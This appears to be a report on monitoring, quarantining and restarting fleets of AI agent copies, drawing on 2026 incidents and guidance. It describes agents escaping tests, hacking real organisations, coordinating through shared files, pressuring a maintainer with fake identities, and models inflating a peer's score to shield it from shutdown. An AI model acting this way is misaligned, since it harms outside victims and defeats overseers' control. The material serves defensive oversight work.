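A copy's actions can look harmless even when they are part of a harmful project. On July 11, a script that the agents had planted on Hugging Face's servers was uploading stolen output to a public dataset. An agent with a different task then opened four of the uploaded files. OpenAI notes that this agent never touched the servers itself. A monitor that saw only its actions would therefore have found little more than a download of public files. Similarly, AISI's *Incident Report* describes an agent that left public messages telling other agents working on the same challenge how to reuse accounts it had created. Later agents found the accounts and used them.

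Yang and colleagues give examples in which no single step is wrong. Pieces of text that are harmless separately can be harmful together, and a series of true reports can lead a group to a false belief. An observer who follows one agent may miss behaviour that involves several agents, passes through a shared file or develops over a long time.

A fleet-wide monitor can add up evidence that is too weak to act on in any one copy. Suppose 2% of healthy sessions contain a mild warning sign, such as a request for a file unrelated to the task. If 1,000 healthy copies each run one session in a day, the operator would expect about 20 to show the sign, give or take four or five. If 50 show it, chance is an implausible explanation. A harmless cause, such as a misleading instruction sent to every copy, could produce the same jump, so the operator would still need to investigate.

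Connections between copies can be as informative as counts. If two copies with unrelated tasks use the same outside account, or one copy reads a file that another left in an unusual place, the operator can inspect both copies. A program can search the logs for such links without interpreting the text, but only if each entry includes the copy's identifier and its task.

Yang and colleagues point out that the wider view concentrates sensitive data and control in the monitoring system, which everyone then has to trust. It also makes that system a valuable target for a compromised copy.

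Sometimes no single operator has records of a whole attack. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe an attack on the Mexican government and water utilities in which the attackers used both OpenAI's models and Claude, so each company's records could cover only part of it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect attackers to divide their work this way more often, and propose an international exchange where AI companies, cloud providers and governments would pool warning signs. An operator whose fleet runs on one model and one set of servers can avoid most of this problem by keeping all its logs together.

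### Copies as judges of other copies

The simplest monitor for a fleet is another copy of the same model, which is already available and as capable as the copies it watches. But it tends to make the same errors, as the voting experiments showed, and some evidence suggests it would also be biased. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 tended to score their own summaries above those by other writers, even when people judged them equally good. A copy that reviews another copy's work may similarly mistake a familiar style for quality.

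More worryingly, copies might deliberately protect each other. In 2026, Yujin Potter and colleagues reported that several leading models did this in staged scenarios, for example by inflating another model's score when a low one would lead to its shutdown. The scenarios made the other model's fate depend on the model being tested, so they are weak evidence of how often a monitor would shield a peer in routine work. They also don't establish a motive, since a model might be imitating stories about loyal machines. Whatever the motive, an operator can't trust the reports of a monitor that protects its peers. The operator can reduce the risk by not telling the monitor which model it is watching or what will happen to a copy it flags.

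Models can still be useful judges of similar models if the question is narrow. OpenAI ran its auto-review system on some of the July transcripts and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. Judging whether a command exceeds a copy's permissions is much easier than explaining everything the copy was doing.

The outside investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of their reading, and one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, found that its analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. This evidence does not fully support Fortune's (2026) conclusion that monitoring a model's reasoning may not be a particularly effective defence. A monitor has to flag runs that deserve attention, which is easier than the analysis the investigators asked for, and a clumsy explanation can be enough for that. Poor analysis would matter a great deal at the next step, when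 staff have 30 minutes to decide whether an alarm is false and are relying on the monitor's summary.

A different model, preferably from another company, is less likely to share the fleet's blind spots, and it would not be reading its own writing, which models tend to favour. But an outside model normally has no access to the internal activity that OpenAI's first-stage classifiers inspect, so it has to read the logs as text, which costs more. The operator may also have to send confidential work to another company. And a different model can fail in the same way, since Järviniemi and colleagues found behaviour similar to Mythos 5's in models from other developers.

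A sensible compromise is to screen every run with cheap classifiers built on the fleet's own model, and to send flagged runs and a random sample of the rest to a different model. If the second model read 5% of all runs, and reading a run cost a fifth as much as producing it, this would add about 1% to the cost of the fleet. Without the random sample, the second model would never examine the runs that the classifiers missed.

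### How much people can read

AISI's July 2026 test gives an idea of how much work a thorough human review takes. The institute ran seven models on hacking challenges in 122 runs, with open internet access and with the developers' filters against hacking switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. In the worst case, an agent invented several online identities to press the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

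This behaviour began on July 25, and AISI discovered it on July 28, when a general security tool detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended every run within an hour. AISI had no monitors on the tests themselves and acknowledges that they could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. It is now adding monitors that check each test as it runs.

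To find out what else had happened, AISI scanned the transcripts automatically and had experts analyse them by hand. According to NeuralTrust, a security company, researchers read all 122 runs, which contained more than 212,000 messages. At ten seconds a message, that would take one person about 15 working weeks. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI also scanned around 40,000 transcripts of older tests by machine, containing close to four million messages. Reading those at the same speed would take one person nearly six years.

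A working fleet produces text even faster. At ten seconds a message, about 85 people would have had to read around the clock to keep up with the agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort. They would have had no time to read the agents' reasoning or tool results.

An operator can still estimate how much the monitors miss by having people read a random sample of the runs that no monitor flagged. AISI already reads transcripts by hand for its published capability tests, to check that cheating has not inflated the results. If reviewers read 300 unflagged runs and find nothing wrong, the operator can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unflagged runs are harmful, assuming the reviewers would have recognised the harm. At the average length of the older transcripts, about 100 messages each, this takes about 83 hours. In a set of 40,000 runs, though, 1% is still 400 harmful runs, and lowering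 the limit to 0.1% would take ten times as much reading.

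## Quarantine, shutdown and recovery

Stopping a copy's process after a monitor raises a convincing alarm can destroy evidence, and it leaves the copy's credentials, messages and notes in place. The operator also has to decide quickly how many copies to isolate, because isolating healthy copies wastes their work, while waiting gives a compromised copy more time to act.

### The order of a quarantine

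AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, advice from Amazon's cloud business to its customers, gives a definite order. An automatic response saves the agent's state, revokes its credentials and then notifies the workflows that depend on it. AWS wants all this to happen within minutes, because an agent may keep running for hours if a person has to start the quarantine. A fleet whose copies share memory needs a few more steps:

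1. Capture the copy's state, including its context, memory, open sessions and any operations it has started but not finished.
2. Revoke its credentials and those of any copies it started.
3. Cut its network connections and its links to other copies, and tell dependent workflows to use a fallback.
4. Freeze everything it wrote to shared memory and files, so that investigators can read it but other copies cannot.
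5. Trace the copies that have already read any of it.
6. End the copy, or restart it from a clean state.

Saving the state first gives the copy a little more time to do harm. The delay is short for text, since a context of a million tokens is only a few megabytes. The operator can hold back the copy's next tool call, which stops the copy without losing its state, but programs the copy has already started will keep running. If one of them is sending out private data, it makes more sense to cut the network first and accept some loss of evidence.

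Unfinished operations are easy to overlook. A payment the copy queued will still go out after the copy is shut down, unless someone finds it in the saved state and cancels it.

AWS revokes an agent's credentials by attaching a deny-all rule to its role, the identity under which the agent works. The role stays in place for investigators to examine.

Revoking a copy's access can fail if other systems keep using old permissions. *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (May 2026), by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and partner agencies, describes a customer-support agent that checks its permissions only at start-up. When an attacker takes over a scheduling tool the agent uses, the agent continues to rely on the old permission decisions. A quarantined copy could keep its access in the same way, so each service needs to check permissions at every request.

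An operator can revoke only the credentials it knows about and controls. Saul (2026), who heads AWS's incident response team for customers, advises organisations to list every role, key, service account and delegation token before an incident. If a copy has found another company's password, only that company can revoke the password.

The trace in step 5 should start from the last time the copy was known to be healthy, which may be long before the alarm. Suppose the copy has written five notes since then and eight other copies have read at least one of them. Those eight have since written 30 notes, which another 60 copies have read. That makes 68 suspect copies. Most of them are probably healthy, because reading a note does not mean following it, so the operator might restrict their permissions while checking them. The operator also has to trace backwards to find the page or message that compromised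 the first copy, and any other copies that read it.

### Why a stopped copy can come back

AWS lists stopping an agent's process without revoking its credentials as a common mistake, because the agent can then restart with the same identity and permissions. The restart may be automatic, since the software that runs a fleet often restarts any process that ends unexpectedly. The copy may also have scheduled programs to run later or created new accounts, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

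A fresh copy can still go wrong if it reads the old copy's memory. Jing and colleagues cite an attack called Trojan Hippo, in which poisoned memory later causes an agent to leak data. Similarly, if the old copy recorded a false change of bank details as "confirmed", its replacement may find the note and pay the attacker.

| What the new copy receives | How it can go wrong again | Safer alternative |
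|---|---|---|
| Shared memory | It retrieves the false entry | A version from before the compromise, plus later entries that someone has checked |
| Project files | It loads an altered rule file when it starts | Files from storage that copies cannot change |
| The old copy's summary | It accepts the attacker's claim as an established fact | Results that a program can verify |
| The original task | It reads the poisoned page again | The task without that page |

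Returning shared memory to an earlier version also discards good notes. If 10,000 copies write 50,000 notes a day, going back three days deletes 150,000 notes to remove perhaps 35 suspect ones. Deleting only the suspect notes saves the rest, but it depends on the trace having found every bad note. Jing and colleagues conclude that shared memory and connections between agents make rollback much harder than for a single agent. A reasonable compromise is to restore the old version at once and add later notes back as the trace clears them.

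Before putting a replacement to work, the operator can give a test copy the same malicious page in a sandbox, without credentials. If the test copy also follows the page's instructions, the replacement has the same weakness, and the operator needs to keep that page away from the whole fleet.

### The October 2026 guidance on AI incidents

In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary guidance on agents that act outside their instructions: the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA. It followed a summer in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from tests and hacked real organisations. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) uses "super intelligence", or SI, the US government's current term for AI. The guidance has ten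 practices in five stages:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls; 2. Prepare the organisation and its staff to respond |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. Validate and secure the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Gather, preserve and study the evidence; 6. Contain and stop unwanted activity |
| Recover | 7. Check and improve containment before restarting agents |
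| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties; 9. Notify the government; 10. Share information publicly |

The list puts saving evidence before shutdown, as AWS's sequence does. The order matters more because the agencies also recommend single-use infrastructure, where each environment is deleted after one run. Deletion leaves fewer files for the next copy to find, but it also destroys the evidence unless the operator has saved a record elsewhere.

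For shutdown, the agencies want organisations to decide in advance how to respond to defined scenarios and to build systems that enforce those decisions automatically. They also call for drills and for ways to block, contain or terminate agents rapidly. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes these plans as "shut down policies" that govern when a model or test should go offline. Organisations should also look for ways an agent could copy its model's weights or run the model unmonitored, because a copy on someone else's computers will keep running even if the operator shuts down all of its own.

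The agencies extend rapid containment to near-misses, events that caused no incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. OpenAI's June 27 alert would have been at least a near-miss if scanning the internal network was outside the agents' task.

The seventh practice calls for the organisation to verify and strengthen its containment before agents resume work. OpenAI's restart on July 7 shows why both matter. The company had strengthened the package server, but a day later agents were using it as a message board again. Verification would have meant checking whether agents could still leave each other messages there. The agencies recommend that both people and AI systems try to break new controls before use, but that AI systems do so only where they could not harm critical systems. According to Johnson, the agencies also want executives to be more involved in decisions to pause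 or restart a project, and to know the risks before they decide.

The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, although the agencies say it may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. Hale (2026) notes in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that the guidance is especially relevant to unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards.

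Its definition of an incident leaves out many compromised copies. A "control incident" occurs when agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action does not count as uninstructed if an attacker directed it, for example through prompt injection or a deliberately planted trigger. The attack on Hugging Face fits the definition because nobody told the agents to do it, but a copy that sends out private data after following instructions on a web page does not.

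Responders often will not know at first whether, say, an odd payment came from a hidden instruction, a long drift or a misunderstanding, so the quarantine should begin the same way for all three. The distinction matters later, when the operator has to decide whether to look for an attacker and whom to notify. NIST is also working on broader guidance. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) covers misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions as well as attacks on AI systems, and lists an update of NIST's general guidelines for cybersecurity incidents as future work.

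### Responses short of isolation

The guidance from May 2026 covers agents in everyday use. Six agencies from five countries wrote it: Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, which contributed two. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. They also recommend several responses that are milder than isolation, which an operator can arrange in steps:

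| Response | When it fits | What a healthy copy loses |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer permissions | An unusual action with no sign of an attack | Some of its tools |
| Human approval | Doubt about a copy whose work is urgent | Time |
| Isolation | Strong evidence against one copy | Its current work |
| Halting a class of workloads | The same problem in many copies | Its current work, along with all similar copies |

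Guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners recommends automatically reducing an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. For example, a copy that suddenly starts reading personnel files could lose access to email while someone investigates. The guidance also recommends rolling back an agent's independence after failures and designing systems so that an agent can still do part of its job when some functions are unavailable.

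Human approval suits actions such as deleting important records or sending data out of the network. The agencies insist that designers or operators decide which actions need it, because a compromised copy could otherwise classify its own actions as harmless. But approval takes a lot of staff time. If 110 suspect copies each ask for six decisions an hour, and each decision takes a minute, the operator needs 11 people working only on approvals.

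The agencies suggest requiring approval from several agents for actions with moderate stakes. He and Yu's tests showed that this is weak protection if the agents are all copies of one model.

Mild responses work best for mistakes and drift. A copy that is looking for a way around its limits may also try to get around the loss of a tool, as OpenAI's agents did when they found new weaknesses in the repaired package server. The operator should isolate such a copy without trying milder responses first.

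OpenAI is building tools to stop runs by workload, agent or type of evaluation. Staff could then end every run of a hacking test without having to find each agent or interrupt unrelated work. This requires accurate labels and a complete list of running models. Without them, the command would miss some runs, as OpenAI's July shutdown at first missed a checkpoint. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend keeping a registry of trusted agents, regularly comparing it with the agents actually running, and denying access to any unlisted agent.

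### Restarting copies without waiting for an alarm

All of these responses depend on noticing a problem. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do. One way to rely less on detection is to restart every copy regularly, whether or not anything seems wrong.

Castro and Liskov added proactive recovery to their PBFT protocol in 2000. A timer that an attacker cannot change makes each replica restart at regular intervals. The replica then loads a clean version of its software, replaces the keys it shares with others, compares its data with theirs and fetches correct versions of any parts that differ. The replicas take turns, so the service stays available. The system can survive any number of faults over its lifetime, as long as fewer than a third of the replicas become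 faulty within one window of time, whose length depends mainly on how often replicas recover.

Suppose a service has four replicas, and each has a 1% chance per day of being compromised without anyone noticing. Four replicas can tolerate one fault. Without recovery, at least two will almost certainly be compromised by the end of a year. If every replica recovers once a day, the service fails only if at least two are compromised on the same day. The chance of that is about 0.06% per day, or 19% over a year. The calculation assumes independent faults, so it is far too optimistic for four copies that share a weakness and read the same page.

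Regular restarts can also slow the spread of a compromise. If copies restart at staggered times every R hours, a newly compromised copy runs for about R/2 hours on average before it restarts. At the earlier rate of two new compromises per hour, restarts alone would keep the spread below the epidemic threshold only if copies restarted more than once an hour. At one new compromise every ten hours, an interval just under 20 hours would be enough. Neither calculation accounts for poisoned notes, which survive the restart.

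The main difficulty in restoring an agent is that each copy's context is unique. A PBFT replica can restore its data from its peers because they all hold the same data. A copy that has spent three days on a programming problem has no peer that knows what it tried and why that failed. Its replacement either repeats some of the work or reads the old copy's notes, which may contain the fault. In Pang's system, an old agent briefs a fresh one before retiring, so a drifted agent could pass on its bad habits.

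Restarts cause little disruption for short, separate tasks, because the operator can use a new copy for each one. For long jobs, it helps to restart when the work has produced something a program can check, such as code that passes its tests. The new copy can then take over the code and the original instructions, and treat the old copy's explanations as claims to verify. If restarting and handing over takes five minutes every eight hours, the fleet loses about 1% of its working time, plus the time new copies spend rediscovering what the old ones had learned.

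### Isolate at once or check first?

Saul recommends preparing a containment decision tree based on what the organisation can isolate without disrupting its business and how much harm doing nothing would cause. An operator can turn these into a calculation using rough estimates.

Suppose a test has flagged 110 copies out of 10,000, of which about 10 are faulty and 100 healthy. A second test would separate them almost perfectly but takes half an hour. Isolating a healthy copy costs $20 in lost work. Restricting its permissions for half an hour costs $2 and prevents 90% of the harm a faulty copy would do. The best choice depends on how much harm a faulty copy does per hour:

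| Harm per faulty copy per hour | Wait for the second test | Restrict all 110 | Isolate all 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $1,000 | $300 | $2,000 |
| $2,000 | $10,000 | $1,200 | $2,000 |
| $20,000 | $100,000 | $10,200 | $2,000 |

In the middle row, for example, ten faulty copies would do $10,000 of harm in half an hour. Restrictions reduce this to $1,000 but add a $200 cost for the healthy copies. Isolation becomes cheaper than restriction once a faulty copy does more than $3,600 of harm per hour.

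If restriction is not possible, the choice is between isolating and waiting. With p as the probability that a copy is faulty, isolating it is cheaper when

p × (harm during the delay) > (1 − p) × (cost of isolating a healthy copy)

If the delay would cause $100 of harm and the cost is $20, isolating a copy is worthwhile only when p is above about 17%. For the flagged copies p is only 9%, so it would be better to wait. If the harm would be $1,000, the threshold drops to about 2%, and the operator should isolate all of them.

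The estimate of harm should include whatever other copies do as a result of the compromise. If each compromised copy compromises two others per hour and none are isolated, one becomes about 2.7 in half an hour on average, so waiting does more harm than the table suggests. The estimates are also unreliable for harm that money can't easily repair, such as the release of medical records. An operator might require isolation on mild suspicion for any copy with access to such data, and use the calculation only for the others.

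### When to stop every copy

Isolating individual copies does little good if all of them have the fault. Several signs point to a shared fault:

- Replacements that start from a clean state go wrong in the same way.
- Copies with different tasks, documents and types of chip show the same symptom.
- The problem began soon after a change to the model, the system prompt or the surrounding software.
- Copies agree with one another but fail a check from outside the fleet.

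To check quickly whether a fault is widespread, the operator can pick 20 copies that no monitor has flagged and give each a task with a known answer. If at least a tenth of the fleet has a fault that shows up in this task, there is at least an 88% chance that one or more of the 20 will fail. The operator should then look at what the failing copies have in common. If they all use the same type of chip or have all read the same document, stopping that group is enough. If they share only the weights and the system prompt, the operator should stop the whole fleet.

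It can make sense to pause all copies of an agent before anyone is sure they share a fault. Suppose pausing 10,000 copies for an hour costs $5 of lost work per copy, or $50,000, and letting them run for that hour with a shared fault would do $500,000 of damage. A pause is then worthwhile if the probability of a shared fault is above 10%. The operator should pause the copies rather than terminate them, so that healthy ones can continue later. Pausing is also risky, because it may interrupt a copy halfway through moving a database. The operator should let such work reach a safe point unless the work itself is the danger.

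A successful jailbreak is a harder case because every copy has the weakness but most have not received the text that exploits it, so a sample of unflagged copies would look healthy. If the operator knows where the text came from and can block it, isolating the exposed copies is probably enough. If the text is spreading through a channel the operator cannot close, or nobody knows what triggered the behaviour, pausing every copy that might receive the text is safer.

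Some fleets do work that cannot stop, such as handling calls for a hospital. AWS recommends that workflows switch to a safe fallback when an agent becomes unavailable. If the copies share a fault, another copy cannot serve as the fallback, so the work has to go to an earlier version, a different model, an ordinary program or people.

### False alarms as an attack

An attacker who cannot take over a copy may still be able to get it quarantined. Suppose an operator automatically isolates any copy whose context contains a known jailbreak. An attacker could put that text on a popular web page, and if 3,000 copies read the page, the rule would isolate all of them even if every copy ignored the text. The attacker could also forge messages in a healthy copy's name, or use one compromised copy to accuse its peers. In a version of this attack in Zanolini's experiments, planted notes made monitors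 block correct payments.

The operator can make such attacks less useful by isolating copies for what they do rather than what they have read. An accusation from another copy can start a check but should not be enough to isolate the accused copy. Signed messages and logs that copies can't alter also make it harder to frame a healthy copy.

A limit on automatic isolation also helps. If the system can isolate at most 200 copies an hour without a person's approval, an attacker cannot shut down the fleet with one web page. But the limit would also slow the response to a real outbreak, and an attacker could use it up with false alarms to protect a compromised copy. The system should therefore isolate the most dangerous copies first. Once it reaches the limit, it can suspend risky actions, such as payments, for all remaining suspect copies while staff investigate.

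Replacing isolated copies quickly also reduces the damage from false alarms. AWS recommends that several people approve restoring a quarantined agent, which prevents a hasty return but keeps a healthy copy out of service longer. The operator can start a clean replacement in the meantime and leave the old copy in quarantine, and then loses only one context to a false alarm, rather than hours of service.

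### Who can give the order

Stopping an agent should need less authority than restarting it, because a mistaken pause usually wastes some working time, while a mistaken restart can let an attack continue. In AWS's design, an incident responder can quarantine an agent manually, but restoring it takes several people. OpenAI's new rule for critical alerts has a similar effect because it makes pausing the default.

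Executives are better suited to deciding whether a project should resume than to giving the first order to stop. Waking an executive before every pause could take longer than the whole attack. In December 2026, after AI-driven intrusions into government systems and critical infrastructure, CISA urged organisations to arrange authorisation in advance (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*). CISA was concerned with outside attackers, but the same preparation would help an operator whose own agents are out of control. Executives could approve shutdown conditions beforehand, so that staff on duty or an automatic system could act as soon as those conditions are met.

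Copies should be able to stop themselves but not to prevent others from stopping them. If a copy could veto its own quarantine, quarantine would be useless against the degraded or compromised copies it is meant to contain. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that agents halt and refer uncertain cases to a person, and that they never change their own privileges.

When one company develops a model and many others run it, each operator can stop its own fleet, but only the developer can correct the weights or withdraw the model from everyone. If a fault affects one copy in 10,000, an operator with 500 copies will probably never see it, while the developer could find it by combining reports from many customers. According to NIST, the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users still needs work. Until that is settled, an operator that stops its fleet because of a fault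 in the weights has no guarantee that other companies running the same model will hear about it.
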